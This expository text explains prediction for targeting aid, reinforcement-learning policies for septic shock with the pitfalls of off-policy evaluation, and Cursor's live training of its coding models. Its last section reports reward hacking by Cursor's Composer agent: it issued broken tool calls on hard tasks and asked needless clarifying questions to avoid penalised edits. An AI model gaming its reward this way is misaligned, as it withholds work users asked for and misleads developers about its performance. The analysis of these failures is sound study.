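Some programmes aim to help the people in greatest need, even if others would gain more. A school might decide it owes most to the 100 pupils with only a 40 percent chance of graduating. A risk score can then identify the right pupils, but the school still has to find something that helps them more than tutoring does.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, tested how much prediction contributes to this goal. They used records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15 percent of the jobseekers' spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. The paper's model explained only 15 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. Even so, an employment office that used it to screen 10 percent of jobseekers would find 28 percent of the long-term cases, compared with 10 percent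 if it chose at random. To find three-quarters of them, it would have to screen about 40 percent of jobseekers.

The office could improve on this by buying better predictions or by hiring more caseworkers. Let $V(\alpha, R^2)$ be the share of the worst off whom it finds when it screens a share $\alpha$ of everyone and its model explains a share $R^2$ of the variation. The *prediction-access ratio* compares equal small improvements in the two:

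$$\text{PAR} = \frac{V(\alpha + \Delta,\, R^2) - V(\alpha,\, R^2)}{V(\alpha,\, R^2 + \Delta) - V(\alpha,\, R^2)}.$$

If the ratio is 3, extra capacity is the better investment unless it costs more than three times as much as better prediction. In a simple model with bell-shaped distributions, the ratio is at least 1 under most ordinary conditions, when predictions are moderately good and the office can screen no more people than are in need. Better prediction helps more than extra capacity when it replaces guesswork or when the system is nearly perfect. On the German data, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 percent fewer of the worst off than a complex model. These figures measure how many people are found, not how many are helped, and assume that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm.

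The best way to split a budget between giving aid and finding out who needs it also depends on how a programme values its results. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) used survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a government that could spend money on $100 cash transfers or on surveys that show who is poor. When the goal was to reach as many people below the poverty line as possible, a typical programme already had about the right balance, and the best plan was to expand both together. When results were instead valued with a standard economic formula that gives more weight to the poorest, the best plan spent much of the initial budget on surveys. Under that formula, $100 for someone living on $500 a year counts about seven times as much as $100 for someone living on $1,000, though both are below the poverty line of $3 a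 day.

Evidence on whether to target individuals or places is mixed. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mashiat and others in which targeting eviction help at individuals worked much better than targeting it at neighbourhoods. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a mathematical model by Shirali and others in which targeting individuals works better only if inequality between places is low and the budget is high. Wisconsin's school districts are very unequal, so the model is consistent with Perdomo and colleagues' finding that individual data added little.

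Waiting can improve predictions, but the people at highest risk may leave before help arrives. *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (2026) studies this trade-off in a model of programmes such as DEWS. After one period, the planner can work out only the average risk in the population. With each further period, the planner can work out two more features of the risk distribution, starting with its spread and skew, but the riskiest people leave first. Wisconsin could avoid part of this trade-off, because a child's school and district already predict dropout well and the state knows both from the day the child enrols.

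## Septic shock treatment learned from records

Septic shock is a severe form of sepsis in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. More than 40 percent of patients with it die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020). Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. Hospital sepsis alarms only warn that a patient is in danger. Some researchers have used reinforcement learning to recommend treatment hour by hour.

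A doctor treating septic shock needs to know what each treatment would do. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes an early model that predicted intensive-care patients' fluid requirements on their second day with 77.8 percent accuracy. If a model like this learns from the amounts doctors gave, it can copy their habits, but it can't show whether a different amount would have saved more patients. Hospitals can't assign doses to patients in shock as freely as Greece could assign virus tests to travellers. Researchers therefore start from old records, which show outcomes only for the treatments doctors gave (bandit feedback).

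### From patient records to a policy

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known early system, the AI Clinician, which was built from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped similar steps into 750 states. The actions were the 25 combinations of five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. The reward at the end of each record was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

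The records show how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each treatment. From these frequencies, the algorithm works out the *action value* $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best treatment at every later step:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, which makes later rewards count for less. The AI Clinician used $\gamma = 0.99$, so a late death counted nearly as much as an early one.

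Suppose patients in some state either stabilise, reaching a state worth 80, or get worse, reaching one worth −20. Ignoring the discount, those values correspond to survival chances of 90 and 40 percent. In the records, 60 percent of patients given a vasopressor stabilised, compared with 45 percent of the others. Giving the vasopressor is then worth 0.99 × (0.60 × 80 − 0.40 × 20) = 39.6, and withholding it is worth 24.8. The policy is therefore to give the vasopressor, and the algorithm uses 39.6 as the value of this state when it evaluates the steps that lead to it.

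This calculation assumes that the state contains everything relevant about the patient. Habli and colleagues point out that the AI Clinician ignores a patient's earlier states, so it could recommend sudden dose changes that doctors would normally avoid. Electronic records also miss some of the fluid that patients lose. The system might therefore recommend more fluid even when a doctor at the bedside could see that the patient already had too much.

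Komorowski and colleagues tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive-care units. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched the policy's recommendations. Wighton reported in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, an Imperial College London announcement, that the team hoped to try the system in British hospitals.

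### When to add vasopressin

A later study looked at a narrower decision, when to add a second drug for septic shock. Doctors usually start with a vasopressor called norepinephrine, and guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if blood pressure stays low, but randomised trials have provided little guidance on when to add it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to look for the best time, in a project called OVISS. They derived their rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals, and validated it externally on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. All the patients were already on norepinephrine.

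Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the model chooses whether to start vasopressin. It uses fixed facts such as age and weight, and 14 measurements that change over time. The reward is a weighted mixture of survival, blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, an organ failure score, and blood lactate level. The discount factor is again 0.99, but the steps are shorter, so a reward a day away keeps 79 percent of its weight.

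In the external data, the rule would have given vasopressin to far more patients than the doctors did, and usually at an earlier stage of illness:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from the start of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score at that point | 9 | 7 |

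Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that following the rule would raise the average reward by 31 points (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 52) on the study's own scale, which does not translate directly into lives. For the 628 patients from the Californian hospitals, the interval for this increase was −48 to 129. In the external data, patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying at each point in time (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). Their odds of needing kidney replacement therapy were about half as high, and their odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

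### Matching the rule and surviving

The odds ratio measures an association, and patients whose care matches a policy can survive more often even if the policy has no effect. Suppose 5 percent of mild cases and 40 percent of severe ones die whatever the doctors do. Doctors usually agree with the policy on mild cases, because those are straightforward, but agree less often on severe ones.

| | Care matched the policy | Care differed |
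|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 900, of whom 45 died | 100, of whom 5 died |
| Severe cases | 300, of whom 120 died | 700, of whom 280 died |
| Death rate overall | 14% | 36% |

The AI Clinician's finding about matching doses could have arisen in this way. OVISS is better protected because its researchers weighted the data to balance the recorded differences between patients. Unrecorded differences could still matter, such as the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control. A doctor who expects a patient to die may also decide against adding another drug, and the study would count this as a departure from the rule followed by a death. The bias could equally go the other way if doctors added vasopressin for patients who looked sicker than their charts suggested.

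Kalimouttou and colleagues made several checks for such confounding. They calculated an *E-value*, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, the formula is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, so the risk ratio here is about 0.90. Its inverse is 1.11, which makes $E$ 1.46, the value the study reports. An unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of departing from the rule and the chance of dying by 46 percent could account for the entire result. An increase of about 27 percent in each would be enough to make the confidence interval include no association. Differences in how sick patients are could easily have effects this large.

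When the analysis also adjusted for characteristics of the hospital and intensive-care unit, the odds ratio in the largest external dataset was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. The researchers also looked for associations that should not exist, and found no clear relation between following the rule and whether patients died in odd-numbered or even-numbered hours. This makes some errors in the analysis less likely, but the test would miss unrecorded severity, which would raise deaths in odd and even hours alike. A more useful check replaced the learned rule with one that always starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins. Care that matched this fixed rule was not associated with lower mortality, so the main result doesn't simply reflect better outcomes among patients treated early.

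The result also depended on modelling choices that medical knowledge doesn't determine. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 and the interval included 1. The association was also not statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward the same weight. They acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effect, and say that use at the bedside requires randomised trials.

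### Three matching patients in 3,000

The estimated gain of 31 points comes from *weighted importance sampling*, a method of off-policy evaluation. In the Greek border study, researchers reweighted travellers according to how likely each policy was to test them. A treatment policy makes many decisions about each patient, so the weight is a product over all of them. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, give the standard formulas:

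$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For patient $i$, $\pi$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient got at step $t$, $\mu$ is the probability that doctors would choose it, and $G_i$ is the patient's total reward. A record counts for more if the new policy would be likely to choose the same treatments.

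Suppose the policy always recommends the same action, and doctors choose that action half the time at each of ten steps. The chance that a patient's care matches the policy at all ten steps is $0.5^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Of 3,000 records, about three match, and the rest have zero weight. If the true survival rate under the policy is 80 percent, there is a 51 percent chance that all three patients survived, which would make the estimated survival rate 100 percent.

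Collecting more records of the same kind helps slowly. The researchers would need about 100,000 records to get 100 matching patients, or about 100 million with 20 steps instead of ten. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) finds in simulations that the error depends mainly on the expected number of informative records, which here is about three (3,000 × 1/1,024).

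Real policies often include some randomness, so most records get a small weight instead of zero. Researchers then report an *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of patients. Three patients with weights of 8, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of 100/66, or about 1.5, because one patient has 80% of the weight.

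*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports effective sample sizes for several sepsis policies and cites another from a 2024 study by Lee and others. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) gives an effective sample size for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke.

| Policy | Patients or stays | Effective sample size |
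|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues, language model guided by estimated values | 500 | 1.9 |
| Pei and colleagues, numerical model that imitates doctors | 500 | 2.5 |
| Lee and others, intensive care | 2,531 | 3.33 |
| Rhee, stroke | 44,894 | about 94 |
| Sun and Tang, various sepsis policies | about 2,760 | 2 to 431 |

Even a model trained to imitate doctors has an effective sample size of 2.5, because small differences from their behaviour multiply over a long stay. Sun and Tang got higher figures partly by capping the weights and by mixing the doctors' behaviour into the policies. Dividing the records into longer steps also helped. For one family of policies, the effective sample size was 26 to 50 with one-hour steps and 306 to 341 with eight-hour steps. But longer steps can hide rapid changes in a patient's condition. The OVISS article doesn't report an effective sample size in its main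 text. Among patients who received vasopressin and would also have received it under the rule, only 14 percent would have started it in the same hour, so exact matches were probably scarce there too.

A low effective sample size can make a policy look nearly perfect. In Sun and Tang's experiments, a score of 100 meant that every patient survived, and the policies with the smallest effective sample sizes scored close to 100 on the validation data. The AI Clinician's score fits this pattern. Its evaluation discounts the final reward at each step, so a survivor with a full 72 hours of data scores $100 \times 0.99^{17}$, or about 84. The policy's estimated value of 84.5 is therefore roughly what it would score if nearly every patient survived, whereas 16.4 percent of the patients in the test data died. Better doses are unlikely to save almost all of them, but an average dominated by a few survivors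 could easily produce an estimate this high.

Pei and colleagues' estimates show how unstable the weights can be. One of the 500 patients carried two-thirds of the total weight in the evaluation of their main policy. The researchers combined the weights with a model of patients' outcomes to score each policy on a scale from −1 if everyone dies to 1 if everyone survives. A policy that chose treatments at random scored −1.5, which is below the scale's minimum.

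The main alternative is *fitted Q evaluation*, which trains a separate model to predict the rewards of a fixed policy. It uses all the records, including those that don't match the policy, but it has to extrapolate to treatments that doctors seldom gave. Pei and colleagues applied both methods to a policy trained in the style of the AI Clinician. The policy scored higher than the doctors under fitted Q evaluation (0.65 against 0.57) but far lower under the weighting method (−0.52 against 0.67). Their own policy scored higher than the doctors under both methods, but at a second hospital the interval for its advantage included zero.

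If the weights are correct, the weighted groups of patients who got different treatments should have similar recorded characteristics. Researchers can check for this balance. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) applied the check to sepsis records and achieved balance only for the first two time steps. The usual methods for limiting extreme weights made the check misleading, because they tend to produce apparent balance whether or not the weights are correct.

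### The optimiser's curse

Choosing a policy by its estimated values creates another problem. Suppose two treatments both have a true survival rate of 60 percent, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low.

| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |

Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 65 percent. This is an example of the *optimiser's curse*, which means that an option chosen because it has the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than that estimate. With 25 treatments instead of two, at least one estimate is almost certain to be 70 percent.

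In reinforcement learning the error can build up, because the formula for $Q$ takes a maximum at every step and passes the result back to the step before. If each of ten steps adds 5 percentage points to a true survival rate of 60 percent, the estimate at the start is 110 percent. Rhee compared the improvement that learned models predicted for their own policies with the estimate from fitted Q evaluation. Across about 450 training runs, the models' predictions were 5 to 131 times as large. Other faults in the models may explain some of that gap, but the optimiser's curse also inflates the predictions.

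The curse also biases a policy towards treatments that doctors rarely tried, because the estimates for those treatments are the noisiest. Komorowski and colleagues limited the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors gave fairly often and discarded changes of state that occurred fewer than five times. This removes the noisiest estimates, but a treatment with a true survival rate of 60 percent still has an 8 percent chance that its first five patients all survive. With 750 states and up to 25 treatments in each, some flukes like this are bound to occur.

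Conservative methods lower the estimated values of treatments with little data. Suppose 620 of 1,000 patients survived on treatment A and all five patients survived on treatment B. The raw survival estimates favour B, 100 percent to 62 percent. The lower ends of the 95 percent confidence intervals are 59 percent for A and 48 percent for B, so a conservative method chooses A. The system at the Greek border instead gave uncertain options a bonus, because it could test more travellers and correct a mistake. A policy learned from old records gets no new data, so nothing corrects an overestimate before the policy is used on patients.

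Pei and colleagues describe several ways to build in this caution. Some algorithms subtract a penalty from the value of rarely recorded actions, and others consider only actions that doctors were reasonably likely to take. In their own system, a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight treatments, possibly with repeats, and a second model picks the one with the highest cautious estimate. Under fitted Q evaluation, this system scored about the same as choosing freely among all 25 treatments, and its choices were closer to what doctors do. The effective sample size was still only 1.9.

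Conservative methods are designed to limit errors from noise, but they don't correct confounding. If doctors routinely gave a drug to patients who were going to recover anyway, thousands of records would show high survival after the drug, and a conservative method would still overestimate its benefit. A very conservative policy also stays close to what doctors already do, so it has less chance of improving on their decisions.

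### What the reward leaves in and out

The OVISS reward includes blood pressure and norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin directly raises blood pressure and lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so a policy could be rewarded for starting the drug even if patients were no more likely to survive. The estimated gain was also positive for survival alone, so these two measures can't account for the whole result. They may still have affected when the learned policy starts the drug, and the mortality result did depend on how the researchers weighted the parts of the reward.

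Rhee's study shows a less obvious way that rewards can mislead. He trained policies on records of stroke patients in South Korea, with a reward based mainly on disability after three months. One policy appeared to improve on the doctors by 0.0101 points, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37, far above the 1.46 in OVISS. But disability after three months depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, the improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. He estimates that this correction would also remove roughly a quarter of any real effect, much less than the observed drop. The high E-value did not rule out this problem because E-values address unrecorded factors that influence treatment, and the problem was in the reward.

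Missing rewards can cause a similar problem. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, consider patients who skip questionnaires about their health because they feel worse. An evaluation that used only completed questionnaires would then overrate the treatment. They estimate the missing answers from the patient's next recorded condition, which works only if that condition carries enough information about how the patient felt.

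Survival is an incomplete goal. *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI Clinician's first author eight years after that system, argues that for some frail patients sepsis is the natural end of life. A model that counts every death as a failure of treatment will tend to escalate treatment, which can prolong suffering. The AI Clinician's designers excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life and the algorithm could have learned false lessons from their decisions. But the resulting policy still aims only at survival. OVISS had no data on survivors' later mental or physical abilities, so its reward couldn't include them either.

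### Trials of fluids and vasopressors

Randomised trials avoid the confounding in old records, and two large ones have compared fluids with earlier vasopressors. CLOVERS, an American trial of 1,563 patients published in 2023, found that 14.0 percent of patients who got less fluid and earlier vasopressors died within 90 days, before going home, compared with 14.9 percent of those who got more fluid. This difference could easily have arisen by chance.

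*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from the ARISE FLUIDS trial. The trial enrolled 1,000 emergency patients at 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, according to MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*. In the first day, the early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid, and the share of patients on vasopressors was 19 percentage points higher. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 2.7 days. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6 percent of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0 percent of the other group. One intensive-care clinician commenting on the trial worried that its main outcome did not show a higher death rate in the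 early-vasopressor group, though that difference was not statistically significant.

The AI Clinician's policy would have had patients on vasopressors 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent under the doctors. When the doctors' vasopressor dose differed from its advice, the dose was lower than recommended three-quarters of the time. The case for less fluid was weaker, because although the policy recommended less on average, doctors who departed from its advice gave more than recommended about as often as they gave less. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their results supported early low-dose vasopressors. The trials provide no evidence that using vasopressors earlier in most patients, with less fluid, improves the main outcomes.

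Neither trial tested the AI Clinician or the OVISS rule. Both compared broad strategies for the first hours of treatment, while the AI Clinician adjusts doses to each patient's condition every four hours. If early vasopressors help some patients and harm others, a trial could find no average difference even though a policy that distinguished the two groups would save lives. The trials are even less informative about OVISS, which concerns a second vasopressor for patients already receiving one. On that question, Kalimouttou and colleagues cite VASST, a randomised trial of vasopressin in septic shock, whose subgroup results suggested more benefit in less severe shock. The difference between subgroups had a p-value of 0.10, so it could reasonably be due to chance.

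Most tests of the learned policies have not involved treating patients. In 2020 Habli and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician was still being evaluated on old data and that nobody was following its advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* later used 24 patient scenarios to measure how its advice changes what doctors prescribe. An experiment like this can show whether doctors would follow the system, but not whether their patients would benefit. Reinforcement learning has been used with patients in settings where mistakes do less harm. For example, the REINFORCE trial used it to personalise messages that encourage people to take their medication.

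A trial of the OVISS rule would have to be larger than ARISE FLUIDS. About 41 percent of the patients in the external data died in hospital. If the rule caused the entire odds ratio of 0.81, and that ratio applied to all hospital deaths, following the rule would lower the death rate to about 36 percent. A trial would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and more if doctors often overrode the advice. Random assignment would be easier to defend than for many treatments, because doctors already differ widely in when they start vasopressin and the guidelines leave the timing open.

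## A coding assistant retrained on users' reactions

A software company can try new versions of its product on users more freely than researchers can try septic shock policies on patients. Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, has done this with two AI systems. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and its reward depends on whether the programmer accepts the suggestion. Composer is an *agent*, a model that carries out a request in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Its reward is based on what users do afterwards, and Cursor has released new versions of it as often as every five hours.

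Both systems get bandit feedback, because users react only to the code the systems offer. Exploration does little harm, since an unwanted suggestion usually wastes a few seconds of a programmer's time.

### When Tab should show nothing

Tab makes a prediction every time the user types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. The code so far is often not enough to predict what the programmer will do next, and in those cases it is better to show nothing.

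The rival assistant GitHub Copilot used a separate small model to filter out bad suggestions, according to a 2022 analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite. The model computed a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15 percent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to decide when to make a suggestion.

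To illustrate the method, Jackson and colleagues use a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance has an average reward of −0.15. Tab gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when acceptance is at least 25 percent likely.

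The threshold is based on a judgement that a good suggestion helps users three times as much as an unwanted one distracts them. If an unwanted suggestion distracted a programmer as much as a good one helped, the rewards would be 0.5 and −0.5 and the threshold 50 percent. Cursor's actual reward also took account of the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more edits there.

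### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor trained Tab with a *policy gradient* method. The model chooses its actions partly at random, and training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely and actions that led to low rewards less likely. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the direction in which to change $\theta$ is

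$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely, and the reward determines how far to move them in that direction or, if it is negative, in the opposite one.

Suppose Tab shows its suggestion in a given situation with probability $q$, and one parameter controls $q$ through a logistic curve. The average gradient for that parameter is then $q(1-q)(p-0.25)$, where $p$ is the fraction of shown suggestions that users accept. If Tab shows the suggestion half the time and users accept 40 percent of those, the gradient is 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.04, so training makes Tab show it more often. At 10 percent acceptance, the gradient is equally large in the other direction. The gradient also approaches zero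 as $q$ does. If Tab stops making a certain kind of suggestion, it gets no more reactions to it, like the lender that stopped making loans in a town after three early defaults.

The average in the formula is over actions that the current model takes, so the data must come from the current version. Data from an older version can even push the model the wrong way. Suppose Tab can offer either a long edit, worth 0.30 on average, or a short one, worth 0.10. The current version offers each half the time, and the correct push is towards long edits:

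$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.30 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.10 = +0.05.$$

An earlier version offered the long edit only 10 percent of the time. If engineers put its data into the formula unchanged, they get

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.30 - 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.10 = -0.03,$$

which pushes Tab towards short edits merely because the old data contain more of them. Engineers could reweight the data, as researchers do with old patient records, but the weights add noise. Cursor's solution was to collect new data after every update. Jackson and colleagues report that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next step.

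The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 in the same amount of work and users would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487. The improvement was almost entirely that the model interrupted users less often with suggestions they didn't want.

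### Composer's five-hour cycle

Developers usually train coding agents in simulations, where the model works on practice tasks and software grades the results. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a simulation can reproduce the computer quite well but not the person giving the instructions. Training on real use avoids this problem because developers don't have to simulate the user.

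In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text or code) from users' sessions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It updates the model's parameters, then tests the new version to check that it hasn't become worse in some unexpected way. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of sessions. As with Tab, fast releases keep the data close to what the current version would produce.

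A user's reaction to an agent is harder to interpret than a press of the Tab key. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around its models. One is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code still in the user's project after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's next messages and judges whether the user was satisfied. The user probably was if they moved on to the next feature, but probably wasn't if they pasted in an error report. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) proposes a similar approach for research, in which some users rate their satisfaction and a model predicts the others' ratings.

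Cursor tested the live training of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users over the same period. Edits persisted in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or margins of error. If 80 of every 100 edits persisted before and the 2.28 percent is a relative change, about two more would persist now. That gain is modest, but a company that releases several versions a day could accumulate many of them. Cursor has since released newer versions, including Composer 2.5, which appears in a July 2026 comparison in *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026).

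### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Live training also led to *reward hacking*, in which a system gets more reward without doing what its designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

Composer has to issue a precisely formatted "tool call" to read a file or run a command. Sometimes the call is invalid and the software can't execute it. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data. Composer then began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them.

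Composer can learn to make broken calls even if none appear in the training data. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure −1, and Composer succeeds at some difficult kind of task 20 percent of the time. A valid attempt then scores −0.6 on average, so training makes valid attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. On easy tasks with an 80 percent success rate, a valid attempt averages +0.6, and training makes broken calls rarer. Discarding a broken call therefore has the same effect as scoring it 0, which is higher than the average score for a valid attempt at a hard task. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scored −1 in this example, a valid attempt would be the better choice even on hard tasks.

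These outcomes were observable, unlike the missing ones in bail and lending. The user could see that the task had failed, and Cursor had a record of the broken call but left it out of the training data.

In the other failure, Composer came to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it didn't write. If users keep an edit 40 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a kept edit and −1 for a rejected one, an edit is worth −0.2 on average and a question is worth 0. Asking another question after the user answers is also worth 0. Jackson and colleagues say the incentive never reversed, and that without correction the share of responses containing edits fell sharply.

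Tab also gets 0 for doing nothing, which is about right because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing and loses nothing. But someone who asks Composer for a change and gets a needless question has to read it, answer it and then wait for the edit. The reward didn't count this extra time and effort, and it couldn't include the result of the edit Composer might have made instead.

Cursor changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing. It had to avoid overcorrecting, because an agent should ask a question when a request is ambiguous, and one that is rewarded too little for asking will make unwanted edits. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate test for unwanted edits, with questions that the model should answer without editing any code.

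### Whether real users expose such tricks sooner

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since a model can exploit a flaw anywhere between collecting the data and calculating the reward. But they argue that it is also "harder for the model to get away with" than in a simulation, where a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempt to cheat in effect alerts the developers to a flaw.

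Neither of their examples supports this very well. Users presumably disliked both the broken calls and the needless questions, but the reward favoured both behaviours until engineers changed it. Cursor caught the questions by monitoring, and a chart of how often the agent edits code would have shown the same decline in edits in a simulation. The Composer 2 report describes similar problems that Cursor found during simulated training, without first exposing paying customers to them. The model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal, and Cursor added rewards to correct this.

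Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it improves the model by definition. That is correct, but reward hacking occurs when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

There is better evidence that automatic graders miss things people would notice. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that had passed automated tests. But those maintainers were examining the code to decide whether it was good enough to include, while a hurried user may check only whether the program runs. So live users are likely to expose tricks that get in their way, but much less likely to expose faults in code that looks fine.

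### Whether accepted code is correct

Code that stays in a project can be wrong, because people remove only the mistakes they find. In this made-up example, two versions of an agent each make 100 edits, of which 80 are correct:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, kept | 75 | 75 |
| Correct, removed because plans changed | 5 | 5 |
| Faulty, noticed and removed | 8 | 4 |
| Faulty, kept | 12 | 16 |
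| Total kept | 87 | 91 |

Version 2 has the higher Keep Rate only because its faults are harder to notice. A reward based on kept code would favour it, although its users end up with more bugs. Checking again after a longer interval would help with faults that cause trouble within weeks, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years.

Acceptance also depends on who is using the tool. Cursor reports that in a study of tens of thousands of its users, junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. Each additional standard deviation of experience was associated with about a 6 percent higher rate of accepting agents' edits. According to the study, acceptance depends on users' thresholds for applying generated code as well as on how well the code matches their intent. The same edit could therefore earn different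 rewards from different people.

Some of the studies that follow measure what happens to whole projects or teams, but none tracks individual accepted edits to see which turn out to be faulty. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The amount of code added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely problems rose by 30 percent and a measure of the code's complexity rose by 41 percent, and both stayed up.

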